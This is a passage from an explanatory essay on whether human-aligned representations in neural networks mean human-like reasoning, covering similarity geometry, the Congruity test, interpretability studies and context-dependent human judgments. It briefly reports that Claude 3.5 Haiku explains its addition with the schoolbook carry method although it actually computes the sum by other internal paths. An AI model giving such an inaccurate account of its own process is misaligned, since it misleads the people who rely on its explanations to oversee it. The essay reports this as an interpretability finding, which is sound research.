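| A–C | 4 | 4.00 |
| B–D | 4 | 4.00 |
| A–D | 4 | 4.04 |
| B–C | 4 | 4.04 |

The two columns have a correlation above 0.9999, and the model picks the same odd one out as people do in all four possible triplets.

A readout that outputs "disease" whenever the second number is positive would label A and C as diseased and B and D as healthy. It would be wrong about B and C, and nothing in the lungs would affect its output. Training could produce such a readout if most of the sick patients in the training data came from North Hospital, because the marker would then predict the diagnosis. The readout could rely on the marker despite its small size, since a weight of 10 turns 0.1 into 1.

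Showing the doctor similar cases would not expose the problem. The X-ray nearest to A is B, which comes from a patient with the same disease. A doctor who saw B next to the output "disease" would reasonably conclude that the system had responded to the lungs. Choosing the similar case using the classifier's own representation guards against a second model persuading the doctor, but it would not expose this problem.

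### How freely can geometry and output vary?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how loosely geometry and output are connected in a simple kind of network. The network multiplies an input *x* by one matrix to get the representation *h*, then multiplies *h* by another to get the output *y*:

h = W₁x

y = W₂h

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation but not the output, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. In the X-ray example, Q could multiply the marker by 10 while the readout divides its weight for the marker by 10. Every output stays the same, but A is now as far from B as it is from C, and the correlation with people's distances drops to 0.5. Conversely, switching the readout from the marker to the lungs changes the output for B and C but not the geometry.

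Braun and colleagues showed how much a network's representations can vary while it still performs its task. They chose weights for one network so that its representations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant, and it still placed items correctly in a hierarchy. They also altered a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits so that its representations of 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

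This freedom makes the usual comparisons less reliable. When the team let networks drift among equally good sets of weights, the correlation between two networks' similarity tables could fluctuate unpredictably, even if both networks computed the same function. How well one network's representations predicted another's depended more on which kind of solution each had than on whether they computed the same function.

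Real networks may have less freedom than this. Braun and colleagues proved that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs ties the geometry to the task, but robustness to noise in the weights does. Such noise adds an average error that grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared numbers in the representations, and the second is the sum of the readout's squared weights. Suppose the X-ray model has to output 1 for North and −1 for South. With the marker at ±0.1, the readout needs a weight of 10, and the total is 104.04: 100 from the readout, 4 from the unused disease numbers and 0.04 from the marker. The smallest possible total is 4, which a network reaches by storing the marker as about ±0.71 and dropping the disease. The geometry would then show what the network uses. Ordinary training is also thought to favour solutions with small weights,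 which may be one reason trained networks often have a geometry that reflects their task.

This is less reassuring for a human-aligned model. Similarity training shapes the representation to match people's judgments, and developers can then add readouts for tasks that played no part in shaping it. In the X-ray example, the lungs dominate the geometry because people care about them, but the readout uses something else. How often this happens in practice has to be measured, because the proofs cover only two-layer linear networks and describe which solutions exist, not which ones training finds.

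### Simple features take up more room

The hospital marker accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the X-ray model's representations, yet it determines every output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that trained networks develop milder imbalances of this kind on their own (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*).

In one experiment, a small network received lists of 32 ones and zeros and had to report two features of each list. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The network learned to report both perfectly for new lists, using the same layer and the same kind of readout. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in that layer and the hard one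 for only about 5%. A plot of the two main directions of variation shows two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one.

One cause of the gap between easy and hard features is the order of learning, because features that a network learns first tend to take up more room in its representation. Another is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and each leaves a different pattern in the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers also counted every pattern of the entries that the hard feature depends on.

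This bias also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained on only the easy feature, and very different from one trained on only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard features could even look less like one another than like networks trained on easier ones. So if a vision model agrees well with people about similarity, the agreement may come mostly from simple features that both represent strongly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that researchers could make the same mistake when comparing two people. For example, two doctors might agree closely about which X-rays look alike but use different signs to make a diagnosis.

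Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result is unreadable without the key, but the program carries out the same steps as an ordinary one. A computation can therefore be orderly even if nobody can read its representations. The technique is too slow for many uses, and Lampinen and colleagues think practical limits like this may push brains and neural networks towards simpler formats, which would also be more alike. They don't conclude that studying representations is pointless. The easy feature does affect the network's output, so someone who found only that feature would have a correct but incomplete account.

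### When similar representations do imply the same algorithm

Representations can still provide good evidence about reasoning if researchers compare them in the right way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test of whether two networks solve a task by the same algorithm. It does not require anyone to know what that algorithm is. The procedure, called Congruity, works as follows:

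1. Find the parts of each network that don't affect its answers on the task.
2. Change or remove some of these parts to make variants of each network. Since the parts that matter are intact, each variant should use the same algorithm as its original.
3. Check whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network.
4. Repeat this with many variants of both networks.

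If the two networks use the same algorithm, the other network is in effect just one more variant, so a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. If they use different algorithms, its own variant should almost always be closer. Let *q* be the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer. The score is

1 − |2q − 1|

It is 1 when *q* is 0.5 and 0 when *q* is 1. The measure of distance depends on how well a linear transformation can turn one network's representations into the other's and back, so stretching the hospital marker would not change the distance.

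To test the score, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. The researchers built each algorithm into 100 different transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with two to six layers. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers revealed little about how they worked.

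Congruity was high for networks that shared an algorithm and lower for those that didn't. Among networks with different algorithms, it was higher when the algorithms were related. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but 0.01 with duplicate-finding algorithms.

The test also worked on language models that its designers had not built. Earlier researchers had found that two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, use different internal components to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between families. A score of 0.13 means that a network's own variant was closer about 94% of the time. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and the reason is unclear.

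Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far apart two algorithms can be, given how similar the representations are. In simplified form, the upper limit is

distance between algorithms ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between representations + slack

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure, for each algorithm, how much networks can differ internally while still using it. The slack covers differences between the two networks' outputs, as well as information that their representations fail to capture. Suppose the last two terms add up to 0.1. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 0.01, the algorithms are at most 0.12 apart. If both are 0.5, the limit is 1.1, and the close match between representations proves very little about how similar the algorithms are.

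There is a lower limit too:

distance between algorithms ≥ (distance between representations − slack) / (1 + L)

L measures how sharply the representation can change when the network's internal workings change slightly. If the representations are 0.9 apart, the slack is 0.1, and L is 1, then the algorithms are at least 0.4 apart. Very different representations are therefore evidence of different algorithms, as long as the outputs are similar and the representation is stable.

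An ordinary human-alignment score is much weaker evidence of shared reasoning than congruity. It usually compares a single geometry, often from a late layer, with people's choices. Congruity uses representations from several stages inside the network, along with variants of the network that show how much similarity to expect when two networks use the same algorithm. Researchers can't make such variants of a person by removing the parts of the brain that don't matter for a task, so congruity can't directly compare a model with a person.

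The limits also depend on outputs, which similarity judgments leave out. In the X-ray example, a doctor who looks at the lungs and a readout that uses the marker disagree about half of the films. This leaves so much slack in the limits that an almost perfect match in geometry is little evidence of whether they reason alike.

Even when the method is used to compare two networks, a high score doesn't show what algorithm they share, and the result depends on which parts the researchers choose to alter. But someone who already understands one network could use a high score as a reason to apply the same explanation to the other.

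### Human-like concepts and unfamiliar arithmetic

Language models are a real case of human-like representations existing alongside unfamiliar methods. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, represents concepts. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", each followed by the right word, and then a new description with the word missing. They treated the representation from which the model predicts the missing word as its representation of the concept.

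These representations predicted several kinds of human judgment:

- On a standard set of word pairs, their similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings. An older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers reached 0.46.
- They matched 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS, even though people saw photographs and the model had learned only from text. That is a little more than half of the distance from guessing to the noise ceiling of 67.7%.
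- They predicted ratings such as how fast or how large an animal is, with a median correlation of 0.82.

Xu and colleagues also compared the geometries of dozens of language models. Models with geometries closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on tests of language understanding and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83). Larger models with more training data tended to have both closer geometries and higher scores, so the correlation doesn't show that the geometry produces the reasoning. Xu and colleagues caution that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it generates ordinary text.

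Evidence of how a model reasons has to come from tracing the process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of features that people can often name, traced which features activate which others, and checked the results by changing features in the original model.

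To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

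Claude's answer is right and its explanation is human-like, but the explanation doesn't describe how Claude did the calculation. The comparison with Xu's results is indirect, because the two teams studied different models and nobody measured how human-like Claude's representations of numbers are.

Earlier work had shown that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, much as a person might picture the year. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how the model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It found that the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the circle.

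Several experiments support this account. The model combines the month and the number in layer 18, at the last word of the question, but the circle of months doesn't reliably appear at that word until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the representation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about months into an addition problem, it usually answered with the sum and never with a month. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of layer 18, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

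The process also accounts for errors that the circle would not predict. When the number of months to add was no more than twelve, most of the model's mistakes came on questions whose answer falls in the next year, even though going past December on a circle is no harder than going past June. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the same model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% accurate over all sums up to 96. For many of the month questions that the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum from inside it, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

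Someone who saw only the circle would be right about how the model stores months but wrong about how it calculates with them, and would be surprised by its mistakes. The model uses the circle for the month in the question and again for the month in the answer. In between, it represents numbers on several other circles, each of which tracks a remainder, such as the remainder after dividing by 2, 5 or 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related method in three mid-sized language models, which represent numbers along a spiral and appear to add them by rotating it.

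Representations can also measurably affect reasoning. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the model QwQ-32B block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replaced the names of the actions, so that "pick up" became "attack". As the model wrote thousands of words of reasoning, its representation of "attack" moved closer to its representation of "pick up". When the researchers copied these improved representations into an early stage of new attempts, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%.

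In the same study, the model that QwQ was developed from showed similar changes in its representations when it read QwQ's written reasoning. Two ordinary models of the same size solved none of the disguised puzzles on their own. So a good representation of the problem helped, but a model also had to produce the long chain of reasoning that builds and uses that representation.

### Changing a feature and predicting the output

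The most direct way to check whether a model uses a feature is to change that feature and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the X-ray example, someone who believes the system reads the lungs would predict that reversing the first number will change the output. It won't, but reversing the second number will.

Lindsey and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". If it reaches this answer by way of Texas, replacing its Texas features with California features should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. In a medical example, the model was given a description of a pregnant patient and suggested asking about visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure. The description never named preeclampsia, but features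 for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem that it had also represented.

A successful test shows that a feature matters, but not that it is the only one that does. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers can only change features they have already found, usually with tools that favour the strongest signals. A large change can also hide the effects of other mechanisms. If a classifier used both the lungs and the marker, a large enough change to the lung feature would determine the output, and the marker would appear to have no effect.

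Strength was also an issue in the months experiment, where the researchers had to amplify the number circles to many times their natural size to change the answer. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete." Coverage is also limited, since Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

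### Errors when cues conflict

A hospital can learn a lot about a model without looking inside it, by testing it on cases where two possible cues point to different answers. Only X-rays B and C show whether the readout uses the lungs or the marker, because the two agree in A and D. Suppose 95% of North Hospital's patients have the disease and 5% of South Hospital's do. A readout that uses only the marker would be 95% accurate across the two hospitals' patients, but wrong on every patient whose lungs and marker conflict.

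The odd-one-out task can test for this if the items create a conflict. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) describes sets of objects in which one has a unique shape and another a unique colour, so the choice shows which property counts for more. The models almost always picked one of these two. The pattern was fairly consistent with four or more objects, but the preference for shape was stronger with three, and the researchers could not find out why. Most similarity datasets use sets of three, so this result is a reason for caution about inferring a general rule from them.

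Even a test with conflicting cues can only distinguish between explanations that its designers have thought of. Designers who don't suspect the hospital marker won't collect films like B and C.

### Explanations that build the output

A third approach is to design the model so that its explanation is part of the calculation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, start from a problem like the one in the X-ray example: a network detects cancer from an irrelevant mark on a scan, while a separate explanation tool highlights plausible tissue. Their networks, called PiNets, calculate the output from the explanation itself:

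output = a + Σ (coefficient of each pixel × value of that pixel)

The constant *a* is a starting value. A neural network computes the coefficients from the whole image, and they also serve as the explanation. If a patch of lung has a value of 0.8 and a coefficient of 2, it adds 1.6 to the score for disease. A marker with a coefficient of 0 adds nothing. The explanation is faithful in the sense that adding these products to *a* gives the output.

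The explanation may still leave out the most important factor, because the network that sets the coefficients can use the marker. It could give the lungs a coefficient of 2 for films from North Hospital and −2 for films from South Hospital. The explanation would then highlight the lungs on every film, even though the marker determined the diagnosis.

Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore also check whether an explanation highlights the relevant parts of the image, whether it stays the same when the rest of the image is removed, and whether the highlighted parts are enough to recover the output. These checks are necessary because one of their simpler designs classified images of shapes accurately while its explanations located the right shapes hardly better than chance. For the last two checks, they keep only the highlighted parts and run the model again. For the X-ray system, that means blanking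 out everything except the lungs. If the coefficients or the diagnosis then change, the system was using something outside the lungs.

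## Whose similarity judgments should a model match, and in which context?

An ordinary embedding gives every pair of items one fixed distance, but people's similarity judgments vary with the question asked, the other items in view and the person judging. A developer who wants a human-aligned representation therefore has to decide whose judgments it should match, and in which context.

### Similar in what respect?

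The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing unless we specify how they are alike. In one of his examples, people compare luggage at an airport. A spectator may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about their owner and destination, so each would sort them differently.

Counting shared properties doesn't solve the problem. If every possible set of objects counts as a property, then any two objects share the same number of properties, which is 2ⁿ⁻² in a world of *n* objects. In a world containing only a lizard, a dog, a fern and a brick, the lizard and the dog share four properties, and so do the fern and the brick. Some pairs are more similar than others only if some properties count for more. Goodman, who called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack", held that the choice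 of which properties count more explains everything that similarity was supposed to explain.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take this criticism seriously but reply that comparing two things systematically fixes the relevant respects. They cite an experiment in which people judged a raccoon and a snake much more similar when the experimenter mentioned pets. The relevant respects also vary with age. A typical five-year-old who is told that a cloud is like a sponge explains that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and release it later.

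If Medin and colleagues are right, similarity judgments shift predictably with context, so a model could learn these shifts. An embedding computed for each item in isolation can't capture them by itself, because it stays the same whatever the item is compared with.

### Judgments that break the rules of distance

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, tested whether similarity is symmetric, as distance is, and found that it often isn't. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Because this preference could be just a habit of speech, he also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order reversed for the second group. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

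Tversky explained this by describing each item as a set of features:

similarity of *a* to *b* = θ · shared − α · (only in *a*) − β · (only in *b*)

People focus on the item they are asked about, so the weight on its distinctive features (α) is larger than the weight on the other item's (β). Suppose two countries share features worth 10 points, and the small one has 2 points of its own and the large one 8. If θ, the weight on shared features, is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the similarity of the small country to the large one is 10 − 1 − 1.6 = 7.4, but the similarity of the large one to the small one is 10 − 4 − 0.4 = 5.6. Odd-one-out data can't reveal such asymmetries, because the task doesn't distinguish between comparing *a* with *b* and comparing *b* with *a*.

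Tversky also found that "similar" and "different" are not exact opposites. When students chose which of two pairs was more similar, 67% picked West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, but 70% of another group picked the two Germanys as the more different pair. People knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more differences. Datasets that ask for the odd one out may therefore measure something slightly different from datasets that ask for the closest match.

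His best-known example concerns the comparison set. Students chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and one of the three varied:

| Third country | Sweden | Hungary | Third country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky concluded that the third country changed how people grouped the others, and therefore how similar they seemed to Austria. But Norway may simply have attracted people who would otherwise have picked Sweden. Sweden and Norway together received 40% of the choices in the second set, compared with Sweden's 49% in the first, a difference of about three people in groups of roughly 35.

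Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated this experiment and a similar one with drawings of faces, using larger samples, and found an average effect of 4.75%. They then had people rank all three options, which shows whether people actually rank Hungary above Sweden or whether Sweden is chosen less often only because some people choose Norway instead. With rankings, the effect fell to 0.41%, not significantly different from zero, according to *Features of similarity*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. An earlier ranking experiment with geometric shapes had found a small effect, with 55% of rankings in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance.

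Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt provide better evidence that fixed distances are not enough to represent people's similarity judgments. They found reliable cases where people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No three fixed distances from the target can produce that order.

### A different geometry for each context

A map can still work if its distances change with the context. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can predict people's judgments very well if each dimension gets a weight that depends on the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, from April 2026, applies a version of this idea to large vision models.

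The human data come from a task in which people saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers combined the two chosen images with each of the six rejected ones to make six triplets, with the rejected image as the odd one out and the query as the context. This produced about a million training triplets.

The model first transforms each image's representation in the same way whatever the context. A small network then turns the query *c* into a matrix A_c, and the similarity of images *i* and *j* is

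s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

If A_c leaves every vector unchanged, this is ordinary cosine similarity, because all vectors have length 1. Otherwise, the query determines which directions get more weight.

In one of the paper's examples, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When the query was a deer, the human choice was the canoe, leaving the two images with animals. The matrix can produce this switch, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each image is scored on how strongly it shows a vehicle and an animal, so that the canoe is (1, 0), the dog (0, 1) and the cart (0.8, 0.6). The cart's similarity is 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog. If a deer query halves the weight of "vehicle" and doubles that of "animal", these similarities become 0.4 and 1.2, and the canoe becomes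 the odd one out.

The table shows how often the models matched people's choices on new trials:

| Model | As supplied | Trained, ignoring context | Trained, using context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

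The improvement of up to 15% reported in the paper's summary is relative. For the AligNet models, using context added about nine percentage points, much more than further training without context did. A single geometry therefore seems to lack something that more human data can't supply.

Some of the gain comes simply from using the query, since participants were asked to find images similar to it and the baseline model ignores it. A fairer baseline would also use the query and reject the image least similar to it, but the paper doesn't test one. The conversion to triplets also assumes that two images that both resemble the query resemble each other more than either resembles the rejected one. This may not hold if a person chooses one image because it shows an animal and another because it shows a forest.

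The method also needs someone to supply the context as a picture, but a doctor's context may be a question, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether a surgeon can remove it. The most similar past cases may be different for each question. The matrix is symmetric, so within one context the model still can't reproduce Tversky's asymmetries.

### When people's answers split

Even in a fixed context, people disagree. Individuals match the majority on only about two thirds of THINGS triplets, and in the pair comparisons of *Aligned Machine*, agreement can be barely better than chance. Exactly two people judged 161 of the comparisons, and they agreed on 52.8% of them. *Aligned Machine* expresses this as Cohen's kappa:

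kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.056, and a similar measure for comparisons with three judges was 0.077.

Of the 399 comparisons with more than one judge, 28.8% were unanimous and 24.3% were exact ties. Both figures depend heavily on how few people judged each comparison, since two people can only agree or tie. The 75 comparisons with 11 or more judgments are more informative. None was unanimous, and the average spread corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28, so on many of these questions most people lean the same way but a sizable minority does not.

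The meaning of an average of such answers depends on why the answers differ. If everyone shares one sense of similarity but sometimes makes mistakes, averaging removes the mistakes. But people may use different criteria. In *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections*, Anderton, Metrikov and colleagues (2018) ask whether eggplant parmesan is more like lasagna, another Italian dish, or baingan bharta, an Indian dish made with eggplant. Suppose half of the population always judges by cuisine and half by ingredients. A model fitted to everyone's answers would rate the two dishes as equally similar to eggplant parmesan, which is nobody's view, and would match only 50% of the choices. A model given each person's criterion could match all of them. The usual noise ceiling therefore limits only models that give everyone the same answer.

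A majority can even be inconsistent when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people rank lasagna, baingan bharta and moussaka by similarity to eggplant parmesan:

| Person | Most similar | Second | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lasagna | baingan bharta | moussaka |
| 2 | baingan bharta | moussaka | lasagna |
| 3 | moussaka | lasagna | baingan bharta |

Two of the three put lasagna ahead of baingan bharta, two put baingan bharta ahead of moussaka, and two put moussaka ahead of lasagna. Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. No single map can reproduce all three majorities.

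Asking the same person twice helps separate slips from stable differences between people. The repeated triplets in THINGS suggested that many differences are stable. *Aligned Machine* has no such repeats, so its disagreements could be either.

Culture may be one source of stable differences, but the evidence is thin. Evers and Lakens describe a study by Zhou and colleagues that used Tversky's drawings of faces. In one set, 6 of 30 Chinese participants and 14 of 31 Australians judged a frowning face the most similar to a neutral one. In the other set, the numbers were 7 of 30 and 13 of 34, a smaller gap. Results from such small groups judging drawings of faces can't show how much cultures differ in general, but they are a reason not to assume that one country's judgments apply to everyone. *Aligned Machine* used only English and recruited participants through social media.

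### Lay judgments and correct diagnoses

In medicine, some similarity judgments are more useful than others. Medin and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which novices sorted physics problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by the principles needed to solve them. Similarly, a layperson may match two chest X-rays by the patient's build or the film's brightness, while a radiologist would compare the lungs.

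Liu and colleagues asked untrained online workers which of two candidate X-rays was more similar to a reference X-ray. In 20.69% of these triplets, the worker chose a candidate with a different diagnosis from the reference over one with the same diagnosis. This figure understates the conflict because the team drew the candidates at random from a collection in which half of the X-rays showed pneumonia. In about half of the triplets, the two candidates shared a diagnosis, so no conflict was possible. In the rest, workers chose the candidate whose diagnosis differed from the reference roughly 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

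Liu and colleagues used simulated users, not people, to test whether removing these triplets made the retrieved cases more useful. The table shows how often the simulated users were right when they saw the nearest case from each class:

| Task and size of representation | Ordinary classifier | All human judgments | Conflicts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, 50 numbers | 67.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
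| Insects, 512 numbers | 87.5% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| X-rays, 50 numbers | 71.1% | 74.2% | 73.2% |
| X-rays, 512 numbers | 72.6% | 77.9% | 80.4% |

Filtering helped with the longer representations and slightly hurt with the shorter ones, though for insects the drop was only one image out of 40. Filtering also made the models worse at predicting people's similarity judgments. For insects, accuracy on new triplets fell from 76.2% to 70.7% with the shorter representation.

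The filter removes human similarity judgments that conflict with the diagnosis, so matching human judgment is not the real target. Filtering this way makes sense for a medical system, but it means any benefit can't be credited simply to the model becoming more human-like. It also requires a known correct label for every case, which a film recommender doesn't have.

Removing the judgments that conflict with the labels doesn't remove the criterion that caused the conflicts. Suppose workers judge X-rays only by brightness, which has nothing to do with the disease. When the candidates have different diagnoses, about half of the judgments would agree with the label by chance and pass the filter. Every judgment between two candidates with the same diagnosis would also pass. The model would still learn that brightness matters.

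In Liu's experiments with invented insects, a simulated person judged similarity only by the two irrelevant features. Training on all of these judgments gave 60.3% accuracy with the retrieved cases. Filtering raised this to 75.9%, but the ordinary classifier, which used no similarity judgments, already reached 75.3%, so filtering kept the judgments from doing harm but gained nothing useful from them.

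A model could instead match experts' judgments, but these may suit only expert users. If a radiologist judges two scans similar because of a subtle pattern that a patient can't see, the comparison won't help the patient understand the diagnosis.

Any group of judges can also pass its biases on to the model. Liu's participants all lived in the United States, and the team warns that judgments based on X-rays from one gender or racial group may generalise poorly to others and lead to unfair results. Filtering judgments by diagnosis wouldn't necessarily remove this bias, because a biased judgment can agree with the label.

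### One shared map or a map for each person

Personal models avoid averaging people who use different criteria, but they need data from each person. Anderton and colleagues found a compromise in which everyone shares one map and each person has their own weights for its dimensions. The squared distance between items *a* and *b* for a given person is

u₁(a₁ − b₁)² + u₂(a₂ − b₂)² + …

where the u's are that person's weights. This is close to how the context-sensitive model works, except that the weights depend on the person instead of the query. It also needs few numbers per person: 66 weights on the published THINGS map, for example, compared with 589,824 for a full matrix applied to ViT-B.

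The researchers tested the method on 100 films and 100 foods. Online workers read that someone wanted one item but couldn't have it, then chose the better substitute from two others or said neither would work. For films, personal weights predicted new answers better than a single shared model did. For foods, personal weights improved the predicted probabilities but hardly raised accuracy. The team thinks people answered less consistently about foods, even compared with their own earlier answers, and personal weights can't capture that kind of inconsistency.

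Allowing for personal differences during training also improved predictions for an average user whose weights were all 1. A service could therefore start new users on the shared map and adjust their weights as it learns about them.

Some workers gave only five answers, so the method keeps weights close to 1 unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Its prior places about two thirds of weights between 0.84 and 1.20. Suppose lasagna differs from eggplant parmesan only in ingredients, and baingan bharta differs from eggplant parmesan by the same amount, but only in cuisine. Someone with weights of 1.20 for ingredients and 0.84 for cuisine would choose baingan bharta as the more similar dish at most 59% of the time, leaving aside "neither" answers. The model can therefore represent a strong personal preference only for someone who has answered many questions.

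Matching one person's similarity judgments works better for recommending films and recipes than for diagnosis. If a viewer cares more about mood than special effects, a film recommender should weigh them the same way. But a diagnostic system that copied one doctor's sense of similarity would also copy that doctor's errors. If the doctor gave too much weight to a lesion's colour, the system would retrieve past lesions of the same colour, and the doctor would be less likely to notice the mistake.

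## Does matching human concepts discard what the machine knows and people do not?

A system helps doctors most when it detects what they miss, and training it to represent patients as doctors do might remove that advantage. The advantage is now large in some areas. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials.

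Training the system to match these physicians' judgments of which patients are alike would mean teaching it from people who were right less than half as often as it was on the hardest cases. The comparison doesn't show why the system did better, and the reason may have little to do with its representations. But it shows why some researchers would rather leave a model's concepts alone and help people learn, name or translate them. Others accept human concepts as a constraint and make the model base every prediction on them.

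### What a human-like geometry can hide

Whether alignment discards knowledge depends partly on how it changes the model. Suppose a model describes skin lesions with two numbers, one for visible appearance and one for a subtle pattern that predicts cancer but that no doctor can see. People's similarity judgments never depend on the hidden pattern, so a matrix fitted to them might multiply that number by 0.1. The table compares a new, malignant lesion with two past ones:

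| Lesion | Appearance | Hidden pattern | Distance from new lesion, before | Distance from new lesion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New (malignant) | 1.0 | 1 | – | – |
| Past case A (benign) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Past case B (malignant) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Before the change, the nearest case is B, which has the same diagnosis as the new lesion but doesn't look much like it. Afterwards, the nearest case is A, a benign lesion that looks the same as the new one. A readout can undo the change by giving the hidden pattern ten times as much weight, so the model's diagnosis can stay correct while the case it shows the doctor suggests the wrong one.

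Here the knowledge is still in the representation, but retrieval no longer uses it. A matrix that multiplied the pattern by 0 would delete it, and retraining the whole network could also delete it if nothing in the training rewarded keeping it. In practice, fine-tuning DINOv2 on NIGHTS lowered its ImageNet accuracy by seven points.

Chess offers some evidence that a strong model's most useful representations can be the ones least like human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which they credit with its superior performance. This doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain anything people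 don't know, because the model may have used the human concepts to work out a good move and then stopped representing them separately.

### Teaching people the machine's concepts

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside it for concepts that people lack, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

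They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's representation. While choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* that gives positions in a preferred continuation a higher score than positions in an inferior one:

v · z_preferred > v · z_inferior

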